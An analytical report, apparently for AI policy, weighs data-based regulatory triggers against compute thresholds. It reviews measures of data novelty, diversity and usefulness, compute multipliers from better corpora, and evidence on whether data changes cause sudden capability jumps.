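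Mindermann and colleagues designed reducible loss to choose which examples to train on next. On Clothing-1M, more than a million web images with unreliable labels, models trained this way matched the accuracy of random ordering in 18 times fewer steps. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels in another dataset, choosing examples by plain loss picked far more corrupted ones than choosing at random, while choosing by reducible loss tended to avoid them. The experiments covered image labelling and two small language tasks. They did not test reducible loss on language-model pretraining or as a way to judge whole datasets.

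To use this measure, a regulator would need a representative sample of the new data and a current model, either the developer's latest or an agreed public one. The regulator would train a copy of that model on part of the sample, then compare the two models' losses on the rest. Mindermann and colleagues save compute by training a small second model on the held-out data alone. That would work poorly for a regulator, because a model trained from scratch on a few thousand solutions would hardly have learned the language they were written in. Continuing to train a copy of the current model is closer to their original derivation, in which the second model learns from both the old data and the held-out data.

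Measuring novelty this way takes little compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter copy on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and scoring another 100 million tokens with both models adds 2.8 × 10^18. The total is less than 1/200,000 of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Access is a bigger obstacle, because the developer would have to provide a sample of its data and probably a model as well.

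The measure has two drawbacks for a regulator. First, rare material scores low, because the held-out data contains few examples like it and the second model's loss stays high. Mindermann and colleagues want this, since they aim for good performance on typical cases, but a regulator may be looking for a few hazardous documents in a huge collection. Second, the expert solutions would have almost no effect on the average score if they were mixed into 15 trillion ordinary tokens, which is the same dilution problem as with the "primarily" test. To avoid this, the regulator would have to score each source separately, and the developer would normally decide what counts as a single source.

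*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for whole datasets. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to it. It can be roughly estimated from an ordinary training run by subtracting the final model's loss from the loss the model had when it first processed each batch, then adding up the differences. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very repetitive data, because the loss falls almost at once. In the paper's experiments at equal compute, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

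Epiplexity in its basic form does not measure novelty, because web text would score high even for a model that had already learned from all of it. The theory can account for what a model already knows, but Finzi and colleagues leave that mostly to future work. Their chess experiments also show a limit of any measure that compares content. They trained models on the same games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. An n-gram count would show almost nothing new in the reordered games, but putting the board first gave higher epiplexity and made the models better at judging positions, though no better at chess puzzles.

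### Spread

Some measures assess how varied a dataset is. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced one that estimates the effective number of different items in a collection. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of n items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that summarise a table of this kind, gives λ₁ to λₙ. The score is:

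Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A hundred identical documents score 1, and a hundred completely different ones score 100. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score about 1.75. The similarity table grows with the square of the number of documents, so 10,000 documents need 100 million entries. For a full training set, a regulator would have to use samples or approximations.

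*seqme* (2025), a software library for evaluating designed biological sequences, describes the Vendi score as "reference-free". The score measures variety within a dataset without comparing it to other data, so a dataset can score high even if it contains nothing new. A regulator could get closer to measuring novelty by scoring the reference corpus with and without the new data, but adding 5,000 expert solutions would hardly change the score.

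The Task2Vec diversity coefficient compares batches of text instead of single documents. A program tunes part of a small language model on each batch and records how strongly each parameter affects the predictions. The coefficient is the average distance between these records:

diversity = average of d(f(B₁), f(B₂)) over random pairs of batches

Here f(B) is the record for batch B, and d is the cosine distance between two records, which depends on the angle between them. *Beyond Scale* (2023) trained models with 51.5 million parameters on equal numbers of tokens and found that more diverse training data gave lower loss on varied test text. This is some evidence that spread affects general performance, though only in very small models.

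Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on collections that differed in one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items covered them, or how far apart the topics were. No measure responded to just one of these. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, where 1 would be perfect. The average distance between pairs of items, a popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, and its results changed with the embedding model.

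The main weakness of spread for a safety rule, though, is that a dangerous dataset may be narrow. A thorough collection of papers on one family of viruses would score low because it is specialised.

### Usefulness

The most direct approach is to estimate what the data does to a model. Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on a test example z′ would change if a training example z had been left out:

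I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient, which measures how the loss on an example changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, measures how those gradients change with the parameters, taken over the whole training set. The score is high when learning from z changes the parameters in a way that also reduces the loss on z′.

Measuring exactly how much each training example influenced a model would mean retraining the model once for every example. Even the formula for estimating that influence takes too much computation for a large model unless it is approximated. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small language models. They trained models with and without all the sentences containing a particular grammatical feature or fact, to confirm where the knowledge came from, and checked whether high influence scores pointed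 to those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact. In earlier work they cite, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Influence scores also describe a model that has already been trained, while a trigger has to work before training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that past influence is a poor guide to future value. Data that helped build an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and other data becomes useful only after the model has learned the prerequisites. The expert solutions might help a strong model a great deal but a weak one not at all, so a regulator could not give the dataset one permanent score.

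They also describe an experiment that shows how coarse document scores can be. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output cut toxicity by at most 10%, while targeting the influential tokens inside documents reduced it by a factor of four to ten.

Zeng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training*, value whole datasets by comparing their gradients with the gradient for a chosen task. Their method accounts for redundancy between datasets. For example, the target gradient might be (1, 1), with two identical datasets that each have the gradient (1, 0.1) and a third that has (0, 1). If each dataset is scored separately by its dot product with the target, the identical datasets score 1.1 each and the third scores 1.0, so a buyer choosing the top two would get the same data twice. Combining one of the identical datasets with the third, at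 weights of 1 and 0.9, matches the target exactly.

The method needs only a small preview of each dataset, which would make a regulator's job easier. However, the values can be negative, apply only to the chosen task, and are meaningful only relative to the other datasets on offer. A regulator would have to specify which ability it was worried about, such as troubleshooting virology experiments, and could miss dangers it had not thought of.

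### Predicting a dataset's worth from small runs

Developers usually skip these estimates and instead train small models on each candidate dataset. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice, using 1,050 models trained on 25 text corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for the largest models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

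Accuracy varied widely by test. Small models predicted results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with very little compute, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were hardly better than chance until the models were nearly full size. On five benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding, scoring the probability that a model gives to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, made more than 80% of comparisons predictable with 0.01% of the large model's compute. For a model at the European threshold, the same fraction would be 10^21 FLOP. But the largest models in the study used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold, so the error rate for frontier models could be quite different.

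The training settings matter too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web corpus with a version that had fewer duplicates. The original did better at one learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, and the other version did better at a slightly higher one. Across 23 datasets, using a very low learning rate for the small models raised the rank correlation between their results and those of carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. This is an easy fix for an honest developer, but unless the rule specified the settings, a developer could choose a learning rate that made a dataset look unimportant.

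These results may not hold for unusual data. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites several findings that scaling laws hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same, and argues that only larger experiments can confirm a prediction from small ones. A regulator using a novelty trigger would rely on small runs precisely when the mix had changed. The studies also compare datasets on general performance, whereas a regulator wants to know whether a dataset adds a particular dangerous ability, perhaps one that small models cannot show.

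### Categories instead of scores

A rule could avoid this measurement by listing kinds of data, such as video or DNA sequences, whose first use in training triggers it. A developer can tell from its data plan whether the rule applies, before it has collected anything, and an official can understand the answer. The biological clause in the American order was a rule of this kind.

Categories still need a reference corpus, because "first" could mean first for the developer or first for anyone. They also need a minimum amount, or a single video clip would trigger the rule. Above that minimum, they treat very different datasets alike. A million hours of security footage would count the same as a million hours of filmed laboratory work, because both are video, and the 5,000 expert solutions would count only as more text. A new modality may also contain little that a model can learn. Finzi and colleagues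 use published scaling laws to estimate that a trillion tokens of video have less epiplexity than the same amount of text.

Scores can make these distinctions, but they depend on technical choices that a developer could dispute or exploit. A legal cutoff for reducible loss would have to specify the current model, the sample, how the data is divided into sources and the training settings, and officials would have to revise it whenever the current model changed. A category is much easier to write into law because it needs only a definition and a list. Scores are better suited to a regulator that already has access to the data and wants to know which parts to examine more closely.

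## How much capability better data adds at the same compute

To weigh data against compute, a regulator would need to express both in the same unit. Researchers do this with a compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same capability:

compute multiplier = compute needed with the old data or method ÷ compute needed with the new one

Multiplying a model's training compute by this factor gives its effective compute:

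effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

If reaching a certain test score takes 10^19 FLOP of training on an old corpus but only 10^18 on a new one, the new corpus has a multiplier of 10. A run of 10^18 FLOP on the new corpus then counts as 10^19 effective FLOP.

### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To find a multiplier, researchers train models on the old and new corpora at several compute budgets and plot score against compute for each corpus. They then pick a score and divide the compute needed to reach it with the old corpus by the compute needed with the new one. On a logarithmic compute axis, the horizontal gap between the two curves at that score gives the multiplier.

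That gap is the same at every score only if the curves are parallel. Epoch AI points out that some improvements also change the slope, so they save little compute in small runs and a lot in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues therefore write the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP.

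Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show that the multiplier from better methods depends on the scale at which it is measured. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the multiplier is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. If the company uses its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, its old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, for a multiplier of 2.5.

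The multiplier also depends on what counts as equal capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Comparing the models by loss would therefore miss o3's large improvement in capability.

Even when measured by loss, the efficiency multiplier depends on the text used for testing. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's pretraining recipe with leading open models. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the multiplier is largest on mathematical reasoning, at 127, compared with 48 on private code and 45 on research papers. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is smallest on mathematical reasoning, at 15, compared with 47 on private code and 35 on research papers.

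Differences in tokenisation also complicate comparisons of perplexity between models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. But as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better. Magic avoids the problem by measuring loss per byte of text.

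### Seven years of recipes and corpora

The most direct evidence on data comes from an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, published in September 2026. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets may have larger effects than older ones. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a public text corpus and a published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

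They trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer. Since losses on different corpora are not comparable, they scored the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

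At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted a simple formula in which each score is an average plus one amount for the recipe and another for the corpus. This explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a better corpus mostly helped whichever recipe they used. The other 12% includes any interaction between recipe and corpus, as well as noise, which was probably substantial because they ran each combination only once.

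Patel and Han measured the joint improvement at a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate factors, 12.0 and 3.7, would give 44. Compute savings may not multiply even when scores add up neatly. Gundlach and colleagues found the same with a group of changes whose separate multipliers had a product of 21.7 but which gave 7.9 in combination. In both cases, a regulator who multiplied the published figures would have overstated effective compute almost threefold.

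### The Pile: newer text, lower scores

The Pile was the one exception to this pattern. It combines 22 sources, including biomedical and physics papers, computer code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. Although it is newer than OpenWebText and much larger and more varied, models trained on it did much worse on the ten benchmarks.

If OpenWebText were the reference corpus, an overlap measure would probably rate the Pile as much newer than another collection of popular web pages. A novelty trigger would therefore flag a switch to the Pile, even though that switch lowered measured capability. Most of the later corpora, by contrast, are selections from Common Crawl, so they contain almost nothing new relative to that archive, yet they gave large gains. Those gains came mainly from better extraction and filtering of text that was already public. A trigger based on new content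 would miss much of the gain that Patel and Han measured.

Patel and Han suggest that the benchmarks, which are written in English web prose, measure little of what a model learns from patents or code. At a fixed compute budget, patent and code tokens also displace more useful ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains on only about 6 billion tokens. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because OpenWebText is so small. They had to extrapolate the Pile's multiplier, so its exact value is uncertain.

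A test of biomedical knowledge or programming might well have ranked the Pile first. This matters to a regulator worried about particular dangerous abilities, because a dataset could give a model one of them and still have a multiplier below 1 on general benchmarks.

The figure of 12 also comes from very small models, the largest of which were trained with a millionth of the compute at the European threshold. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer that trains on trillions of tokens would have to repeat the remaining text many times. Small runs probably also understate the value of better recipes, because much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large runs stable and affordable. The experiment left out post-training, synthetic data, text written by experts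 and most other new sources, which are the kinds of data most relevant to a novelty trigger.

### Data progress or algorithmic progress?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had earlier proposed almost the same experiment and predicted that the datasets would account for most of the gain. Epoch AI considers Millidge's argument the best it knows of that most "algorithmic progress" is really progress in data.

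Millidge argues that model design has changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that people test. Millidge also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data to the big laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

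Millidge offers this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen comparison does not hold compute fixed, because Qwen3's dataset is bigger as well as better. If the argument is right, benchmarks also overstate the advantage of the newer data. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the same progress differently. Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain component by component. They took a small modern language model, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together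 by less than a factor of ten.

They then compared whole designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, needed less compute than the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The gap was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, this trend gives a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and training tokens adds a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes add 2.6:

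352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their unrounded total is 3,360. The switch to transformers and the better balance account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions comes from developers spending more compute on a few designs whose advantage grows with scale.

The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and is fragile. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their work put the total at 6,930, and revision has since roughly halved it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the earlier figure.

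Gundlach and colleagues used the same web corpus, C4, for every run, so they did not compare datasets. Drawing on other research, they estimate that better data gives a gain of a factor of three or less, and they call that figure highly uncertain. Fogelson, one of the authors, has since stressed that they do not claim data accounts for the rest of the gap, and that they measured loss rather than performance on practical tests.

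The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the largest gain in the other account. They also tuned the balance of parameters and tokens in every combination, which removes the gain from rebalancing. The remaining model-side changes are mostly small, and the two experiments give similar estimates of their value, 3.7 and 2.6.

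Epoch AI weighed the two explanations before Patel and Han published, and concluded that both matter but neither fully explains the numbers. A tenfold gain each year would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to architecture when the two designs are so similar. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. Epoch AI leans towards data to explain the most recent year it looked at, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute.

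### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the yearly gain from data and methods together vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three- to sixtyfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where much of the uncertainty comes from. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and assumed that a model's capability is k × log(compute) + b. Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the data and methods. The yearly gain is then:

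yearly gain = exp(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

A rise of 0.297 and a k of 0.168 give a yearly gain of about 6. But the estimate of k rests on only three model families, all versions of Llama. The first two give yearly gains of 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. The median efficiency gain is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. This method produces high figures when the first model to reach a level used an unusually large amount of compute, because later models then look very efficient.

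| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public corpora and recipes, 2019–2025, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods without data, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | About 1.8–2.6× (slope test above) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
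| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, forecast | All training, cheapest model at each level | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |

The range for Patel and Han is narrow because it comes from a controlled experiment on small models, and it is weak evidence about frontier models. The older averages may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Extra compute lowers loss, as do better data and methods, so this faster decline does not translate directly into a yearly multiplier.

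Averages also hide differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. It attributes frontier advances mainly to growth in training compute, and only modestly to shared algorithmic progress and developers' own technology.

### One run on both sides of the line

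Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on web data of 2025 quality. With Patel and Han's multiplier for data, its effective compute is:

2 × 10^25 × 12 = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The model's ordinary compute is a fifth of the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and Illinois, but its effective compute is more than twice that threshold. Any multiplier above 5 would put its effective compute above the threshold.

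However, the multiplier of 12 compares 2025 data with 2019 data, and the Biden administration chose the 10^26 threshold in 2023. Patel and Han's average gain from data is a factor of 1.51 a year. If the gain had been even over time, 2025 data would have a multiplier of only 2.3 relative to 2023 data, and the model would fall below the threshold.

| Assumption | Multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
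|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 2025 data against 2023 data | 2.3 | 4.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Upper estimate for data in Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 2025 data against 2021 data | 5.2 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Barely |
| 2025 data against 2019 data | 12 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2025 data and recipe against 2019 | 15 | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes |

With 2021 as the base year, the error range alone determines whether the model exceeds 10^26 effective FLOP. Patel and Han's estimate of the yearly gain from data ranges from 1.45 to 1.57 times within one standard deviation, which puts the model between 8.8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 effective FLOP. Estimates that include methods as well as data have even wider ranges. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times would put the same run anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 10^27 effective FLOP after a single year of progress.

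Nobody could measure the multiplier directly at this scale. Confirming a multiplier of 12 would require training a model on the 2019 corpus with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the compute of the run in dispute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would take about 28 trillion tokens, so the model would have to go through OpenWebText about 3,000 times. Its scores would almost certainly stop improving long before the end. If they never reached the newer model's scores, the multiplier would be undefined, because no amount of compute could make up for the older data. A regulator would have to choose a more recent base year and extrapolate from much smaller runs.

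## Whether changes in data cause sudden jumps

If better data raised capability at a steady rate, legislators could adjust a compute threshold on a schedule and would have less need for a separate data trigger. The case for a data trigger is stronger if new data sometimes brings a capability jump, a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Testing whether this happens requires specifying numerically how much larger the gain must be.

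### Measuring a jump

One option is to count how far a model is ahead of the earlier trend, in years of progress at the old rate:

jump in years = (actual score − score the old trend predicted) ÷ yearly rise in the old trend

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 provides an example. Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scores 118.6 and GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 128.3, a rise of 4.5 points a year. At that rate, a model released in December 2024 would score 131.0. The version of o1 released that month scored 142.3, which is 11.3 points, or 2.5 years, ahead of the trend.

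This result depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104.3 to 122.2, and the choice of earlier models matters too:

| Earlier trend | Rise per year | Predicted score for o1 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 4.5 | 131.0 | 2.5 years |
| Same, with GPT-3.5 at the bottom of its range | 11.1 | 135.0 | 0.7 years |
| Same, with GPT-3.5 at the top of its range | 2.9 | 130.0 | 4.3 years |
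| GPT-3.5 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model from any developer in May 2024 | 6.2 | 135.9 | 1.0 years |

If a law defined a jump as two years of progress, o1 would qualify under two of these four trends.

A single high score also can't show whether progress jumped once or permanently sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a graph of Anthropic's models made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's evidence counts against a single jump with no change in the rate of progress. But dprkay found that a jump at the Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper fits the points quite well.

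The measurement scale can also create or hide jumps. METR's time horizon is how long people take on software tasks that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The overall rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), alternative treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

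### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first debated sudden jumps as an effect of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

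Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all n tokens are right:

expected score = p^n

When all ten tokens of an answer must be correct, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the score from 11% to 35%, and raising it to 0.99 lifts the score to 90%. The score rises sharply while the underlying skill improves gradually. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly.

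That objection explains many of the original examples, but later work has found sudden changes that it does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that performance on some abilities stays at chance until pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under continuous metrics. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, so a smooth average can contain many small jumps. These changes were surprisingly consistent between runs.

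An all-or-nothing metric may also be the right one for judging danger, since a ten-step laboratory procedure can fail if one step is wrong. In that case the jump in usable ability is real, but a regulator who also tracked partial credit could anticipate it. Showing that data causes jumps requires holding the model and the compute fixed, but researchers earlier in this debate mostly compared models of different sizes.

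### Experiments that changed only the data

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied how training data affects in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In each training sequence, a 12-layer transformer received eight labelled characters and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look back at the examples.

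In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight examples. In the others, the characters were random. To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the model two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each and newly assigned labels. Guessing would score 50%.

Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 characters strengthened it. The model needed both bursts and a large number of rare characters. Two older architectures trained on the same data never did better than chance at in-context learning.

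Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others:

P(character of rank X) ∝ 1 ÷ X^α

At α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned from context but did not memorise. At high values of α, it memorised the common characters but lost the ability to learn from context. At α = 1, which is close to the pattern of word frequencies in many languages, it did both well.

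These effects are gradual, and the paper gives no threshold for bursts or for the number of characters. The researchers correctly predicted that language-like data would help, but they had to run the experiments to find out how much was enough. In-context learning also tended to fade as training continued, so a test at the end of training could miss an ability the model had earlier.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer threshold. Each training sequence contained input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers varied the number of distinct rules but always trained on 128 million sequences.

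With up to about 64 rules, the model did as well as possible on the rules from training but could not solve new ones. With many more rules, it learned to solve new ones. For a smaller version of the model, the threshold was about 2^11.5, or 2,900 rules. Above that threshold, the model learned much as it would have from an unlimited supply of rules. Training four times longer made little difference to the learning curves, so the models below the threshold did not fail simply because training stopped too early.

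Raventós and colleagues located the change by training models on different numbers of rules. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection does not apply to this experiment, which measured average squared error and so gave partial credit. The standard theory of optimal prediction would not have given the threshold, because a perfect predictor for a fixed list of 2,900 rules treats every sequence as following one of them and would fail on a new rule. The models generalised to new rules because they departed from that ideal.

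In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a predictable threshold in how much models learn from a data mixture. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model remembered. Below a critical share of biographies, models remembered almost nothing even after long training, but above it they quickly learned more. Increasing model size with the mixture fixed had a similar effect.

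Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and spends it where it reduces the average loss most. A simplified version of the argument starts from the scaling law for web text, in which loss falls in proportion to 1/M^α for a model of capacity M. Each extra unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A unit spent on biographies saves a fixed amount, g, because the facts are unrelated. If biographies make up a share r of the data, they become worth learning when:

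r × g > (1 − r) × k ÷ M^(α+1)

Here k is a constant. A larger model has already learned the easiest patterns in web text, so it starts learning the biographies when they make up a smaller share of the training data. The exponent α describes how loss falls with the number of parameters, and a published estimate puts it at 0.34. With that value, a model ten times larger has a critical ratio r/(1 − r) about 22 times lower. If the small model needs 10% biographies, the larger one needs about 0.5%.

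This matters to a regulator because a developer could train a small model on a mixture with 1% hazardous documents, find that it learned nothing from them, and then train a large model that learned most of them. Testing several small models with different shares of hazardous documents would show how the critical share changes with model size, but only for a dataset that someone had already thought to test.

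All three experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so their critical values are weak evidence about frontier models. But the experiments do show that changes in data alone can make an ability appear or disappear. They varied how often items recurred, how many distinct tasks there were, or how much of the mixture came from one source. None added a new modality or source, so a legal category such as "first use of DNA sequences" would have missed all of these changes.

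### The acceleration of 2024

Evidence about leading models is harder to interpret because developers change many things at once. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these breaks were real. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures, using only results up to a certain date, and compared how well each curve predicted the next six months, repeating the test with later dates. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the break was both a jump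 and a change of slope. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Epoch AI lists three changes that arrived within a few months of one another: developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models wrote out their reasoning, and models used more compute on each answer. The three measures that accelerated also lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a sudden acceleration could easily go undetected.

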